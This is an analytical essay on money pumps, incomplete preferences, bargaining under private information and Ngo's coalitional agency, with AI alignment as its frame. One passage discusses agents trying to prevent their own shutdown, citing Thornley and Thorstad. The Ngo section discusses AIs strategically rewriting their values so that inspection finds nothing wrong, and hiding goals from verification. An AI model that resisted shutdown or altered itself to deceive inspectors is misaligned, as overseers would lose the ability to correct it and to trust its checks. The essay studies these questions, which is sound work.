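The group starts with X. An outsider offers to replace X with Z for a fee of 0.01 from each subagent, and Q and R vote for the change. The outsider then offers Y in place of Z for the same fee, and P and Q vote for it. Finally, the outsider offers X in place of Y, again for the same fee, and P and R vote for that. The group is back at X, each subagent is 0.03 poorer, and the outsider has collected 0.09. At each step, two subagents gain 1 before the fee and the third loses 2. If each subagent had a veto, the third would have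 blocked the change.

The voters can avoid this series by reasoning backwards, but Gustafsson's version of the money pump, in which the outsider asks for payment first, still works on them. The outsider offers to let the group keep X for a small fee. If the group refuses, the outsider offers Y, and if the group refuses again, Z. Q and R would vote for Z at the last stage. Foreseeing this, P and Q would vote for Y at the middle stage. P and R therefore vote to pay the fee at the start.

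One reader of *Why Subagents?* asked whether a mind's subagents might decide by majority or plurality instead of unanimously. Another reader replied that only some subagents are strong enough to block any given decision, and among those the process looks unanimous. But unanimity among those subagents protects a composite only if they include every subagent that stands to lose. Q could not block the last change in the example, and it lost 2 plus the fee.

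### What John and David's vetoes cost them

A composite that nobody can money-pump may still refuse offers that would have led to something better. *Why Not Subagents?* lists these utilities for John and David.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few offers, each to trade their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and accept only if both prefer the new topping. Trading mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni would raise both their utilities by 1. But John would veto the first trade, which would lower his utility from 2 to 1, and David would veto the second, which would lower his from 3 to 2.

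Under the contract Wentworth and Lorell propose, John gives up his veto on the step from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on the step from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But if one step comes up much more often than the other, the contract can be bad for one of the two men.

Suppose that on 20 of 100 evenings, John and David have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes completely, David gains 2 on each of the 20 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 80, a net loss of 40. Suppose instead that John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/4. Then all 20 mushroom evenings change to anchovy, and on average 20 of the 80 anchovy evenings change to pepperoni. On average, the pair has anchovy as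 often as before, but has 20 evenings of pepperoni in place of 20 of mushroom, and John and David each gain 20.

The general proof works the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either of them. They complete the two missing comparisons at random and adjust the probabilities until the third option comes up as often as before. This is always possible because the third option's frequency changes continuously with the probabilities. The only remaining change is that the agent sometimes ends up with the better of the other two options instead of the worse one. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent free to make such contracts has a reason to keep making them until it has a utility function.

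With values of 0.50 and 0.60, the choices of S and B are strongly incomplete in this sense. The pair prefers "S has the item and each subagent has an extra penny" to "S has the item", but it won't exchange either for "B has the item", or exchange "B has the item" for either.

John and David clearly gain from the randomised contract, because each has a higher expected utility under it. It is less clear that a single agent with the same incomplete preferences gains. On any given evening, the contract only replaces mushroom with anchovy, or anchovy with pepperoni, and the agent can't rank either pair. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that a rational agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes, which favours the contract. The article rejects a rival principle, Statewise Maximality, under which the agent need not prefer the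 contract because it never ranks the outcome without the contract below the outcome with it in the same state.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their setup is odd because John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they respond to offers. If many vegetarians were willing to give sausage for mushroom, for example, a far-sighted pair would accept mushroom to trade it for sausage. Wentworth and Lorell suggest using the subagents' long-run valuations instead of their immediate utilities, or imagining that a designer or an evolutionary process fixes the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance.

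### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley prompted Wentworth and Lorell's post by proposing incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems willing to shut down. He replied that they had tested only one decision rule, a myopic veto rule, under which an agent looks one step ahead and refuses any trade that lowers one of its utility functions. Thornley agrees that such an agent can end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, but he blames the rule rather than the incomplete preferences.

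He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rejects a series of trades if another available series leads to a result at least as good on each of its utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. An agent that has mushroom and foresees both offers will accept anchovy, because refusing would leave it with mushroom, which is worse than pepperoni on both utility functions. It may then keep anchovy or trade it for pepperoni.

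The Caprice Rule also prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent has pepperoni and can trade it for anchovy, then trade anchovy for mushroom. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they leave it with mushroom, which it likes less than pepperoni. Under the rule, an agent that has given up pepperoni won't accept mushroom. Thornley argues that following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

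If an agent doesn't foresee the offer of pepperoni, Thornley thinks missing it is like not buying a lottery ticket that happened to win. The agent never learns that its preferences made it miss anything, so it has no reason to change them. Wentworth answered that many agents are between foreseeing an offer and not foreseeing it, because they think about the future without knowing which trades they will be able to make. Thornley thinks such an agent should treat anchovy as a gamble that may or may not lead to pepperoni. If it has no preference between that gamble and mushroom, he doesn't count keeping the mushroom as a dominated strategy. A commenter who compares final outcomes state by state disagreed.

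Thornley also questions how much a short-sighted agent gains from completing its preferences in advance. Suppose the agent can't rank A and B, and is equally likely to face a situation where choosing A means missing something better than A or one where choosing B means missing something better than B. If it chooses A with probability p, it makes a dominated choice with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Committing to always choose A, or always B, helps only if one situation is more likely than the other. In Thornley's view, Wentworth and Lorell have shown that a far-sighted designer can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent, but not that a capable agent will turn itself into an expected utility maximiser.

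### Petersen's rule and what it proves

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives this reply a formal basis. Its choice rule starts from Strong Maximality, which comes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. An agent following Strong Maximality first discards every option that it strictly disprefers to another. It then discards any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If an agent prefers Z to Y, is indifferent between X and Y, and can't rank X against Z, it discards Y, then X, and chooses Z.

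Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proves that this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. This means there is no cycle of options in which the agent finds each at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Preferences can be Suzumura consistent without being complete or transitive.

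Petersen applies Bradley's procedure to whole plans instead of single options and gives the agent a memory. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may follow a plan only if the plan survives the procedure now and no other surviving plan was better at an earlier point. The memory only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences allow but don't require it to do so. The original myopic pizza committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

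He proves that agents who satisfy Suzumura's condition and know what each choice leads to are unexploitable even if they only look one step ahead. They need to plan to be opportunistic. Under his rule, an agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at every step is opportunistic if it knows what each choice leads to. It is also opportunistic when chance events intervene, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end doesn't need this restriction, but Strong Maximality without the memory isn't enough to make it opportunistic. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it is the easiest case.

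These theorems contradict Wentworth and Lorell's claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. They also mean that a composite's refusal to exchange two allocations in either direction is not by itself a sign of a defect. But the guarantee covers only what the agent can foresee. Petersen gives the example of an agent that chooses between two options it can't rank, without realising that one leads to something better than the other, and may later regret its choice. He blames the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences, since an agent that was indifferent between the two options could make the same choice.

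### Whether the gaps survive

Wentworth doubted that an agent under Petersen's rule would still have incomplete preferences in any useful sense. He argued that it picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the plan an agent happens to choose doesn't reveal what else it would have accepted. He compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay.

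An agent with incomplete preferences can also behave in ways that a complete ranking wouldn't predict. Suppose it prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but can't rank any version of A against any version of B. Given A, A+ and B, it may take A+ or B. Given A+, B and B+, it may still take A+, although an observer who had concluded that it was indifferent between A+ and B would predict that it always takes B+.

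Petersen also proves that gaps in an agent's preferences persist if it discovers new choices among known outcomes. When new outcomes appear, past choices can rule out some later ones, but if the agent can rank outcomes only within groups and not across them, at least one outcome per group stays open to arbitrary choice. One critic objected that anyone able to build an agent that follows this rule could build one with complete preferences at least as easily. This may be true, but then the reason to give an agent complete preferences is convenience rather than the threat of exploitation.

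Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on the uses and costs of incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. An agent with no preference between staying on and being shut down would lack this motive. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences. The machine must not block a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person doesn't want. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a system's performance. His objection could hold even if no outsider could money-pump such a system.

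### Following the rule as a committee

Petersen points out that his results concern a single agent with incomplete preferences, not a group of subagents. A composite faces a difficulty that a single agent does not. For example, under either Thornley's or Petersen's rule, an agent with John and David's combined preferences trades mushroom for anchovy when it foresees an offer of pepperoni. But it is then free to keep the anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom he gave up.

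Let r be the probability that the pair moves on from anchovy to pepperoni. John's expected utility from accepting anchovy is 1 + 2r, compared with 2 if they keep the mushroom, so he consents only if r is at least 1/2. David's is 3 − r, compared with 1 if they keep the mushroom, so he consents whatever r is. Once they have anchovy, though, David wants to keep it. If he still has his veto, r is 0, and John, foreseeing this, vetoes the first step.

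A single agent can adopt Petersen's rule on its own, but John and David can follow it only if David makes a binding promise to accept pepperoni at least half the time. To follow the rule, a composite whose subagents keep their vetoes therefore needs much the same contract that Wentworth and Lorell proposed. John can work out what to ask for because he knows David's utilities, whereas S and B would have to negotiate their promise without knowing each other's values.

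## Whether a better outcome was open to the subagents

A strategy is dominated only if a better one was available. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator could have bought the hygiene training instead of the transplant. But neither S nor B can choose to "sell at 0.55 when our values are 0.50 and 0.60", because neither knows when those are their values. They can only choose a way of bargaining, which also determines what happens at every other pair of values.

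The second best leaves out every sale where B's value exceeds S's by less than 1/4. Suppose S and B try to fix this by keeping the double auction's prices for larger differences and adding a sale at the midpoint of the reported values for smaller ones. If both report honestly, the patched procedure makes every worthwhile trade and never leaves either worse off than under the second best. But S, whose value is 0.50, expects to gain about 0.047 by reporting honestly and about 0.073 by claiming 0.65. If B's value is 0.60, the false claim also prevents a sale that the patch was meant to add.

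### Efficiency at three stages

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. The concepts differ in whether we judge the parties' welfare before anyone knows a type (ex ante), when each party knows only its own (interim), or when everyone knows all of them (ex post). They also differ in whether we compare a procedure with every conceivable alternative or only with those that are incentive compatible. A procedure is incentive efficient at a given stage if no incentive compatible alternative dominates it at that stage.

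The second best of the running example fares differently under the six standards.

| Stage of judgement | Compared with every procedure | Compared with incentive compatible procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: no values known | Dominated | Dominated, if S and B can bind themselves in advance |
| Interim: each knows its own value | Dominated | Undominated |
| Ex post: both values known | Dominated | Undominated |

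The patched procedure, with honest reports, explains every entry in the middle column. In the top right entry, the binding contract does better than the second best. If S and B sign it before learning their values, each gets an expected 1/12, compared with 9/128 under the second best. If either may withdraw after learning its value, the contract is no longer available, and the second best is undominated at this stage too.

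The interim entry on the right can be proved by contradiction. Suppose an incentive compatible procedure without a subsidy left every type at least as well off as the second best does, and some types better off. No type expects a loss under the second best, so none would expect a loss under this procedure, and both subagents would willingly take part. The procedure would then meet every condition that the second best has to meet and produce a larger joint gain, which is impossible because the second best has the largest gain those conditions allow. The ex post entry follows because a procedure that was better at every pair of values would also be better for every type.

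This matters for the coherence argument because its second premise, that capable systems avoid dominated strategies, is only convincing for alternatives the system could have adopted. Some composites fail even when only those alternatives are considered. Suppose S and B always use the fixed price of 1/2. A seller with value c below 1/2 then expects to gain (1/2 − c)/2, while under the second best it expects (3/4 − c)²/2, which is larger by (c − 1/4)²/2, an amount that is never negative. Sellers with values between 1/2 and 3/4 gain nothing at the fixed price and something under the second best, and the same holds for buyers in mirror image. So the second best is at least as good for every type, and S and B are passing up an improvement they could have had. The comparison is less clear ex post, because when the seller's value is 0.45 and the buyer's is 0.55, only the fixed price produces a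 sale. The double auction in which S always asks 1 and B always bids 0 fails even more obviously.

What we can blame subagents for therefore depends partly on when they can make agreements. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how the timing of commitment limits what contracts can achieve. He starts from an argument similar to the Coase theorem, which says that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement. On this argument, parties who can choose a mechanism before observing their private information should be able to reach incentive efficiency, whereas contracting afterwards may add restrictions. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which all the parties reject an incentive-efficient rule, which raises the separate question of whether such a rule survives a new proposal.

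Efficiency also depends on which information an exchange may use. In *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, Hahn and Yannelis distinguish exchanges based on private information, on common knowledge and on pooled information, and identify efficiency concepts that preserve incentive compatibility, even against groups that misreport together. In the running example, S and B have common knowledge only that both values are uniform. If the exchange could depend only on that, the item could change hands always or never, and the expected joint gain would be zero either way. With pooled information, they could reach the first best.

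### After a failed bargain

The three stages leave out what people learn from an outcome. Liu (2023), in *Cooperative Analysis of Incomplete Information*, points out that marriages, jobs and business networks often have no planning stage, and that people can make new arrangements once they have seen how the old ones turned out. For instance, customers in an insurance market may choose different contracts according to their risks, which reveals those risks. A rival insurer can then offer each customer full coverage on tailored terms, which upsets the original arrangement.

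S and B face this problem if they can see each other's offers. In the linear equilibrium, each offer corresponds to a single value, so B can infer from S's ask that S's value is 0.50, and S can infer from B's bid that B's value is 0.60. After the auction fails, they both know that a sale at 0.55 would help them both, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't make it.

If S and B expect to reopen the deal, however, their first offers also affect the later bargaining. S then has a reason to ask for more than 0.58, since B will use the ask to estimate S's value. The revelation principle also covers these longer games, so the average joint gain still cannot exceed 9/64. To reach 9/64, S and B may have to give up a gain that both know is available, or hire a clerk who collects the offers and announces only whether the bid met the ask.

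### A pizza contract with a secret

In Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example, everyone knows how much John dislikes anchovy. Suppose instead that only John knows. As before, John and David have mushroom on 20 evenings, when they could switch to anchovy, and anchovy on 80 evenings, when they could switch to pepperoni. John offers to give up his veto on the switch to anchovy if David gives up his veto on the switch to pepperoni with probability q.

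Let a be John's utility from anchovy, compared with 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. Over the 100 evenings, the contract changes their utilities by these amounts:

John: 20(a − 2) + 80q(3 − a)

David: 40 − 80q

David will accept any q up to 1/2. If a is 1, as in the original example, John will accept any q of at least 1/8. Suppose they agree to meet halfway between the least John would accept and the most David would accept. If John reports a honestly, q is 5/16, John gains 30 and David gains 15. If John claims that a is −1, he seems to need a q of at least 3/16. The halfway point then rises to 11/32, where John gains 35 and David gains 12.5, so John overstates his dislike.

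The exaggeration doesn't destroy the agreement here, because some terms suit both men whatever John's secret is. Under the original terms, with q at 1/4, John's utility from anchovy cancels out, so he gains 20 however much he dislikes it. The men only need to know how often each offer comes and that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom to sign this contract. So Wentworth and Lorell's construction is more robust to private information than the list of utilities suggests. A composite that faces a steady stream of offers may be able to find contracts that don't depend on some of its members' secrets.

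This is harder when a choice comes only once. Suppose the pair has mushroom tonight, can switch to anchovy, and expects no later offer of pepperoni. The switch would raise David's utility by 2, and he can compensate John with money, which for simplicity counts one for one with utility. If John knows David's gain, he can ask for just under 2 and refuse anything less. David will accept, so the switch goes ahead whenever John's loss is smaller than his price. The pair therefore makes the right choice even if John lies about how much he would lose.

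Suppose instead that David makes a single final offer, and thinks John's loss is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 3. He does best by offering 1, so the pair miss a worthwhile switch whenever John's loss is between 1 and 2. If only one of them has private information, they can avoid this by letting that person name the terms. But if David's taste for anchovy is also private, John no longer knows how much he can ask for. John's veto is then like the item that S holds, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies.

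### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, who co-authored the model that treats a neural network as a pool of subagents, proposed in 2025 that we think of intelligent agents in general as coalitions. In what he calls coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent may consist of smaller ones.

Ngo starts with the standard view of how expected utility maximisers combine. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies, under assumptions that look reasonable, that if the group maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted average of its members'. Ngo considers Alice and Bob, who each care only about their own amount of cake and value every additional slice equally. If they maximise a weighted average of their utilities, they will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent about who gets it. They could toss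 a coin, but then the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. They also have to ask each other for their utilities, and either could lie.

One commenter replied that a merger between two AIs should at least be Pareto optimal, since otherwise they would agree on a better merger. On this view, they should build an agent that maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each partner is responsible for some of the couple's decisions, their choices may not fit together. They could avoid this by making one partner a dictator who takes the other's interests into account. But the other partner would have to trust the dictator to keep doing this, and may reasonably prefer to retain some power and accept some inefficiency.

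Ngo concluded that we need a different conception of rationality from Pareto optimality when agents can only merge in ways that they can construct from their existing selves. Incentive efficiency already provides much of this. A group still shouldn't pass up an improvement for all its members, but the only options that count are procedures its members would follow. The commenter's argument still works within those limits. If S and B are using a fixed price and could both do better with the double auction, they should switch.

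*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a related problem, in which two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into a rational AI but willing to merge into an "irrational" one. Alice and Bob's cake can illustrate this if the cake cannot be divided. Neither will join an agent that is certain to give the cake to the other, but both may join one that tosses a coin. If that agent strictly prefers the coin toss to giving the cake to either of them, its preferences violate expected utility theory. A bargain that the subagents can accept may therefore produce a composite that looks incoherent as a single agent.

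### Procedures that members can trust

Ngo suggests that subagents that can't guarantee each other's honesty should agree on an incentive-compatible way of making decisions. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Alice divides the cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers, so Alice can secure half of the cake by her own standards. He also suggests giving each subagent control over one type of decision, choosing a subagent at random to decide, voting between two options, or letting one subagent delegate to another.

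He has the subagents bargain over procedures because they cannot foresee every situation they will face. An agreement about outcomes has to specify what to do in each case, whereas a method of deciding can cover cases that nobody considered. The subagents would also choose the method early, perhaps before they know what they will want from a particular decision. S and B would both sign their binding contract at that stage.

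But Ngo also wants commitments that others can easily trust, and that contract is a poor fit. If its terms turn out badly for S, S has much the same reason to break its promise as the loser of Alice and Bob's coin toss. S and B would need less trust in each other under a procedure they would still accept after learning their values, but they would gain less on average.

Incentive compatibility alone is also a low standard. If S has sole control of the item and never sells, S has no reason to lie, but no worthwhile trade happens. Even "I cut, you choose" does not always reward honesty in the ordinary sense. If Alice knows that Bob wants only icing, she can cut a small piece with slightly more than half the icing and keep most of the cake. Ngo acknowledges that incentive compatible procedures are hard to design and reason about.

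Ngo suggests that a coalition use prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for plans, and voting for values. In the auction, subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the resulting reward. He argues that a rational subagent will never bid more than the reward it expects. One reader replied that it might overbid to mislead the others and benefit later. Even without such tricks, a ceiling on bids doesn't make them honest, because a subagent can still underbid, as B does when it bids 0.48 for an item worth 0.60 to it.

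For voting, Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. This gives pairs of subagents an incentive to move both their votes to a compromise. He notes that if they can bargain over their votes, they may start from extreme positions to get larger concessions, as John does when he exaggerates his dislike of anchovy.

### Proving a value instead of reporting it

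All of these limits assume that S can claim any value it likes. Another commenter on Ngo's proposal suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their internals verifiably, on condition that the other side does the same. The commenter argued that AIs that could credibly give up deception would choose to do so, and would get a first-best outcome instead of a second-best one. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union are supposed to have knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off the warning radar, a spy could report that no attack was coming.

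If S and B could prove their values, they could adopt the patched procedure and agree that no sale takes place unless both do so. S could no longer claim 0.65 when its value was 0.50. It could only prove 0.50 or forgo the sale, and it would never lose by giving the proof because the price always lies between the two values. The same is true of B. They would make every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, and every type would do at least as well as under the second best, so the second best would be dominated at the interim stage by a procedure that S and B could actually use. This doesn't violate Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because nobody has to pay S to be honest if S can't imitate a seller with a higher value.

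The standard theory of disclosure is about whether parties will reveal such proof without an agreement that requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the central argument in 1981. Suppose everyone knows that B values the item at 1, and that the price will be halfway between 1 and what B believes S's value is. S can prove its value at no cost or say nothing.

If no seller offered proof, B would assume an average value of 0.50 and pay 0.75. A seller with a value of 0.90 could get 0.95 by proving it, and every other seller above 0.50 would also gain by offering proof. Once they do, B infers that a silent seller has a value between 0 and 0.50, with an average of 0.25. Sellers above 0.25 then offer proof as well, and B's estimate of the rest keeps falling until B infers that a silent seller has a value of 0. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers disclose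 their values one group after another without anyone forcing them to.

The essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* draws a similar inference about machines, in which it includes institutions such as governments and companies. It argues that they have no legitimate right to refuse a check that reveals only the relevant properties, and it treats refusal as "a confession" when the check brings no significant risks.

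### When silence does not give a subagent away

Unravelling is less complete if proof is expensive. In the example with B's value at 1, suppose that proving a value costs S 0.05. Sellers with values below 0.20 then stay silent, and B assumes their average value is 0.10. A seller at exactly 0.20 could raise the price by 0.05 with a proof, which only covers the cost. Disclosure is also wasteful here, because B values the item at 1, so a sale is always worthwhile and a fixed price of 1 would secure it without any proof. Sellers spend an average of 0.04 on proofs that change only how they divide the gain with B.

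S's value stays secret more often when B is unsure whether S can prove it. Suppose again that proof costs nothing, but that a quarter of sellers, spread evenly over all values, can't provide it. B can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a low value or is unable to prove a high one. Sellers who can prove their values then do so only if those values are above 1/3. In general, if a share u of sellers can't provide proof, the cutoff is √u/(1 + √u). Even if u is 1 percent, sellers who could provide proof stay silent if their values are below about 0.09.

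A subagent may also refuse an inspection because the inspection would reveal more than how much it values the item. If B has to examine all of S's internals to find that value, B might also learn how S will bargain over everything else. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* allows for this by limiting its argument to checks without significant risks. If S could have innocent reasons for refusing, B learns much less from the refusal.

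Bargaining power can matter more than the cost of proof. Suppose B's value is private again, and B makes S a single final offer. If S proves that its value is 0.20, B offers 0.20 whenever its own value is higher, and S gains nothing. If S stays silent, B offers half of its own value, and S expects to gain 0.09. Every seller with a value below 1/2 prefers silence for this reason. Sellers with higher values never receive an acceptable offer while silent, so proving their values would not make them worse off.

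If they do so, the expected joint gain rises from 1/8 to 7/48, or about 0.146. That is slightly more than the second-best gain without proof, about 0.141, but less than the first-best gain of 1/6. So the ability to prove values can help a composite even when half of its possible sellers don't disclose theirs. To reach the first best, S and B also need to agree on how they will divide the gain after disclosure, so that a subagent that proves its value gets some of it.

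A party without proof might send a costly signal, such as spending money that a party of a different type would not find worth spending. Liu finds conditions under which mutual signalling removes the private information that affects which networks are stable. In that model, linked parties already observe each other's characteristics, and unlinked parties can send signals before forming a link. The result identifies networks that can last, but it doesn't guarantee that S and B would be better off after paying for their signals. In a single sale between parties with independent values, they probably wouldn't be, because Babaioff and colleagues find that burning money doesn't help.

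### Building a successor together

A more drastic solution is for S and B to stop being separate agents. *Trade or merge?* (Dai 2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because they have different information. Merging avoids some of these costs but creates others, since the owners must make sure that the people running the larger company act in their interests. Dai suggests that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their goals.

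A commenter on Ngo's proposal described a way to do this safely, crediting the idea to Tim Freeman. Suppose one AI, A, wants to convince another, B, that it runs a particular program. They jointly monitor the construction of a new AI, A′, and both see that A′ runs that program. A then hands over its resources to A′ and shuts down. In an earlier discussion of joint mergers, one participant proposed a safeguard against a partner that fails to hand over its resources. The two AIs can program their successor so that, if either of them defaults, the successor acts exactly as the other would have, which means neither risks anything by transferring first.

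Building a successor could solve the problem of enforcement. If John and David could build one that always moved on from anchovy to pepperoni, David could not go back on his promise. But S and B would still have to decide which values to write into their successor. If the successor gives the item to whichever of them reports the higher value, they have the same reasons as before to misreport their values.

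Ngo made this objection about AI systems, replying that joint construction helps only if the original program contains an explicit utility function that the AIs can copy and combine. If A is an uninterpretable neural network, B can watch every step of the construction and still not know what goals the finished system will have. A is then like the seller in the disclosure example who has no means of proof, and B may be unable to tell whether A can't explain its goals or is hiding them.

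He added that even an explicit utility function may be the product of strategy. Suppose A lies to B that it needs more cake because going without makes it very angry. A can then rebuild itself as an agent that really does get angry, and joint construction will confirm its claim.

In the running example, this could prevent the trade. Suppose S and B can prove their current values and have agreed to trade at the midpoint of those values whenever B's is higher. Before the inspection, however, each can change its own value without penalty, and each judges the outcome by its original value. Choosing a new value is then the same as choosing an offer in the double auction. In the linear equilibrium, S changes its value to about 0.58 and B changes its value to about 0.48, so they don't trade. Both proofs are genuine, and by the new values no gain has been missed, so an inspector who arrived at this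 point would find nothing wrong.

One commenter proposed that the AIs investigate how each acquired its goals. They could examine training records, or a superintelligent AI could simulate the other and make a good guess at its original utility function. In the running example, this would restore the first best if S and B could prove the values they had before any strategic changes. Ngo doubted that intelligence alone would make such guesses reliable, because a more intelligent AI is also better at deception. Its behaviour when it was less capable might not settle the matter either, since it is hard to distinguish a sincere change of goals from improved concealment.

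Ngo thinks that how easily agents can merge depends more on whether their goals are legible than on whether they maximise expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because their goal is close to maximising shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite countries by reducing each country's interests to those of its ruling family. Another commenter worried that this pressures agents to simplify their goals before they understand what those goals should be. A subagent could then join an efficient coalition by giving up some of the interests it wanted the coalition to serve.

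## Bets an outsider can place against the group

In the earlier examples, outsiders mostly tried to make money by buying, selling or moving something. An outsider can instead offer S and B bets on each other's behaviour. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) uses bets of this kind to extend the Dutch book test from one person to a group.

Nau and McCardle start from the idea that a player who chooses one strategy over another apparently expects to do at least as well with it, given what she thinks the others will do. She should therefore accept a small bet that pays her whatever the chosen strategy earns, minus what the other strategy would have earned against the same moves by the others. The bet takes effect only if she chooses that strategy. They imagine the outsider giving each player a sealed envelope for every strategy, with the stakes inside. After the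 players have moved, each opens the envelope for the strategy she chose.

Each bet is between one player and the outsider, but the outsider cares only about her total across all the bets. Nau and McCardle assume that everyone knows the payoffs and that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a player in every outcome.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two subagents, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Row's payoff first.

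| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each subagent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If Row cooperates rather than defecting, it accepts a bet that gives it 3 − 5 = −2 if Column also cooperates and 0 − 1 = −1 if Column defects. No belief about Column could make this a good bet, and Column accepts the same bet if it cooperates.

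Suppose the outsider stakes 1 on this bet with each subagent. She collects 4 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does, and nothing if both defect, so she can't lose. A defector accepts the opposite bet, which pays it 2 or 1, so she stakes nothing on that one. She therefore profits from any cooperation but earns nothing from mutual defection, even though mutual defection is worse for both subagents than mutual cooperation.

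Cooperators who lose these bets can end up richer than defectors. With a stake of 0.1, two cooperators each pay the outsider 0.2 and keep 2.8, while two defectors pay her nothing and get 1 each. The cooperators would have done better still by refusing the bets, but their losses to the outsider are a poor measure of how well they cooperate with each other.

### Joint coherence

For the general definition, let a(i, j, k) be the stake that the outsider places on the bet player i accepts for choosing strategy j over strategy k. Stakes can't be negative. In an outcome s, where player i plays sᵢ and the others play s₋ᵢ, the players' total receipts from the outsider are

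T(s) = Σᵢ Σₖ a(i, sᵢ, k) × [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ)]

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. An outcome d is jointly coherent if no choice of stakes makes T(s) zero or negative in every outcome and strictly negative in d. In other words, the outsider has no riskless way to profit from d. This is a stricter standard than avoiding a sure loss, because it also condemns outcomes in which the players lose money while other outcomes would have let them break even.

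In the prisoner's dilemma, the outsider can profit from each cooperator separately. Nau and McCardle also consider groups in which every member's choice looks defensible on its own. They take this game from the economist Douglas Bernheim:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row might play Top because it expects Column to play Right. Column would play Right if it expected Row to play Bottom, Row would play Bottom if it expected Left, and Column would play Left if it expected Top. Each choice is a best response to some belief, but each player must believe it can outguess the other.

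The outsider stakes 1 on every bet that a player accepts for choosing Top, Bottom, Left or Right. If the players choose Top and Left, Row loses 12 on its two bets and Column wins 9, so the outsider keeps 3. She also keeps 3 in the other corners, and 1 if exactly one player chooses its middle strategy. She breaks even only if they choose Middle and Centre, so this is the only jointly coherent outcome.

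It also has the lowest joint payoff in the table, 6, while every other outcome totals 7. Row and Column would each expect more, 3.5, if they tossed a coin to decide between Top-Left and Top-Right, but whoever lost the toss would want to change its move. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the arrangement that is better for both exposes them to the outsider's bets because they cannot enforce it.

### Correlated equilibrium

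Joint coherence has an equivalent description in terms of probabilities. Suppose a mediator picks an outcome at random and privately tells each player only its own move in that outcome. The probabilities she uses form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying, given what its recommended move reveals about the others' moves and assuming the others obey. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are statistically independent.

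Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, gives this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
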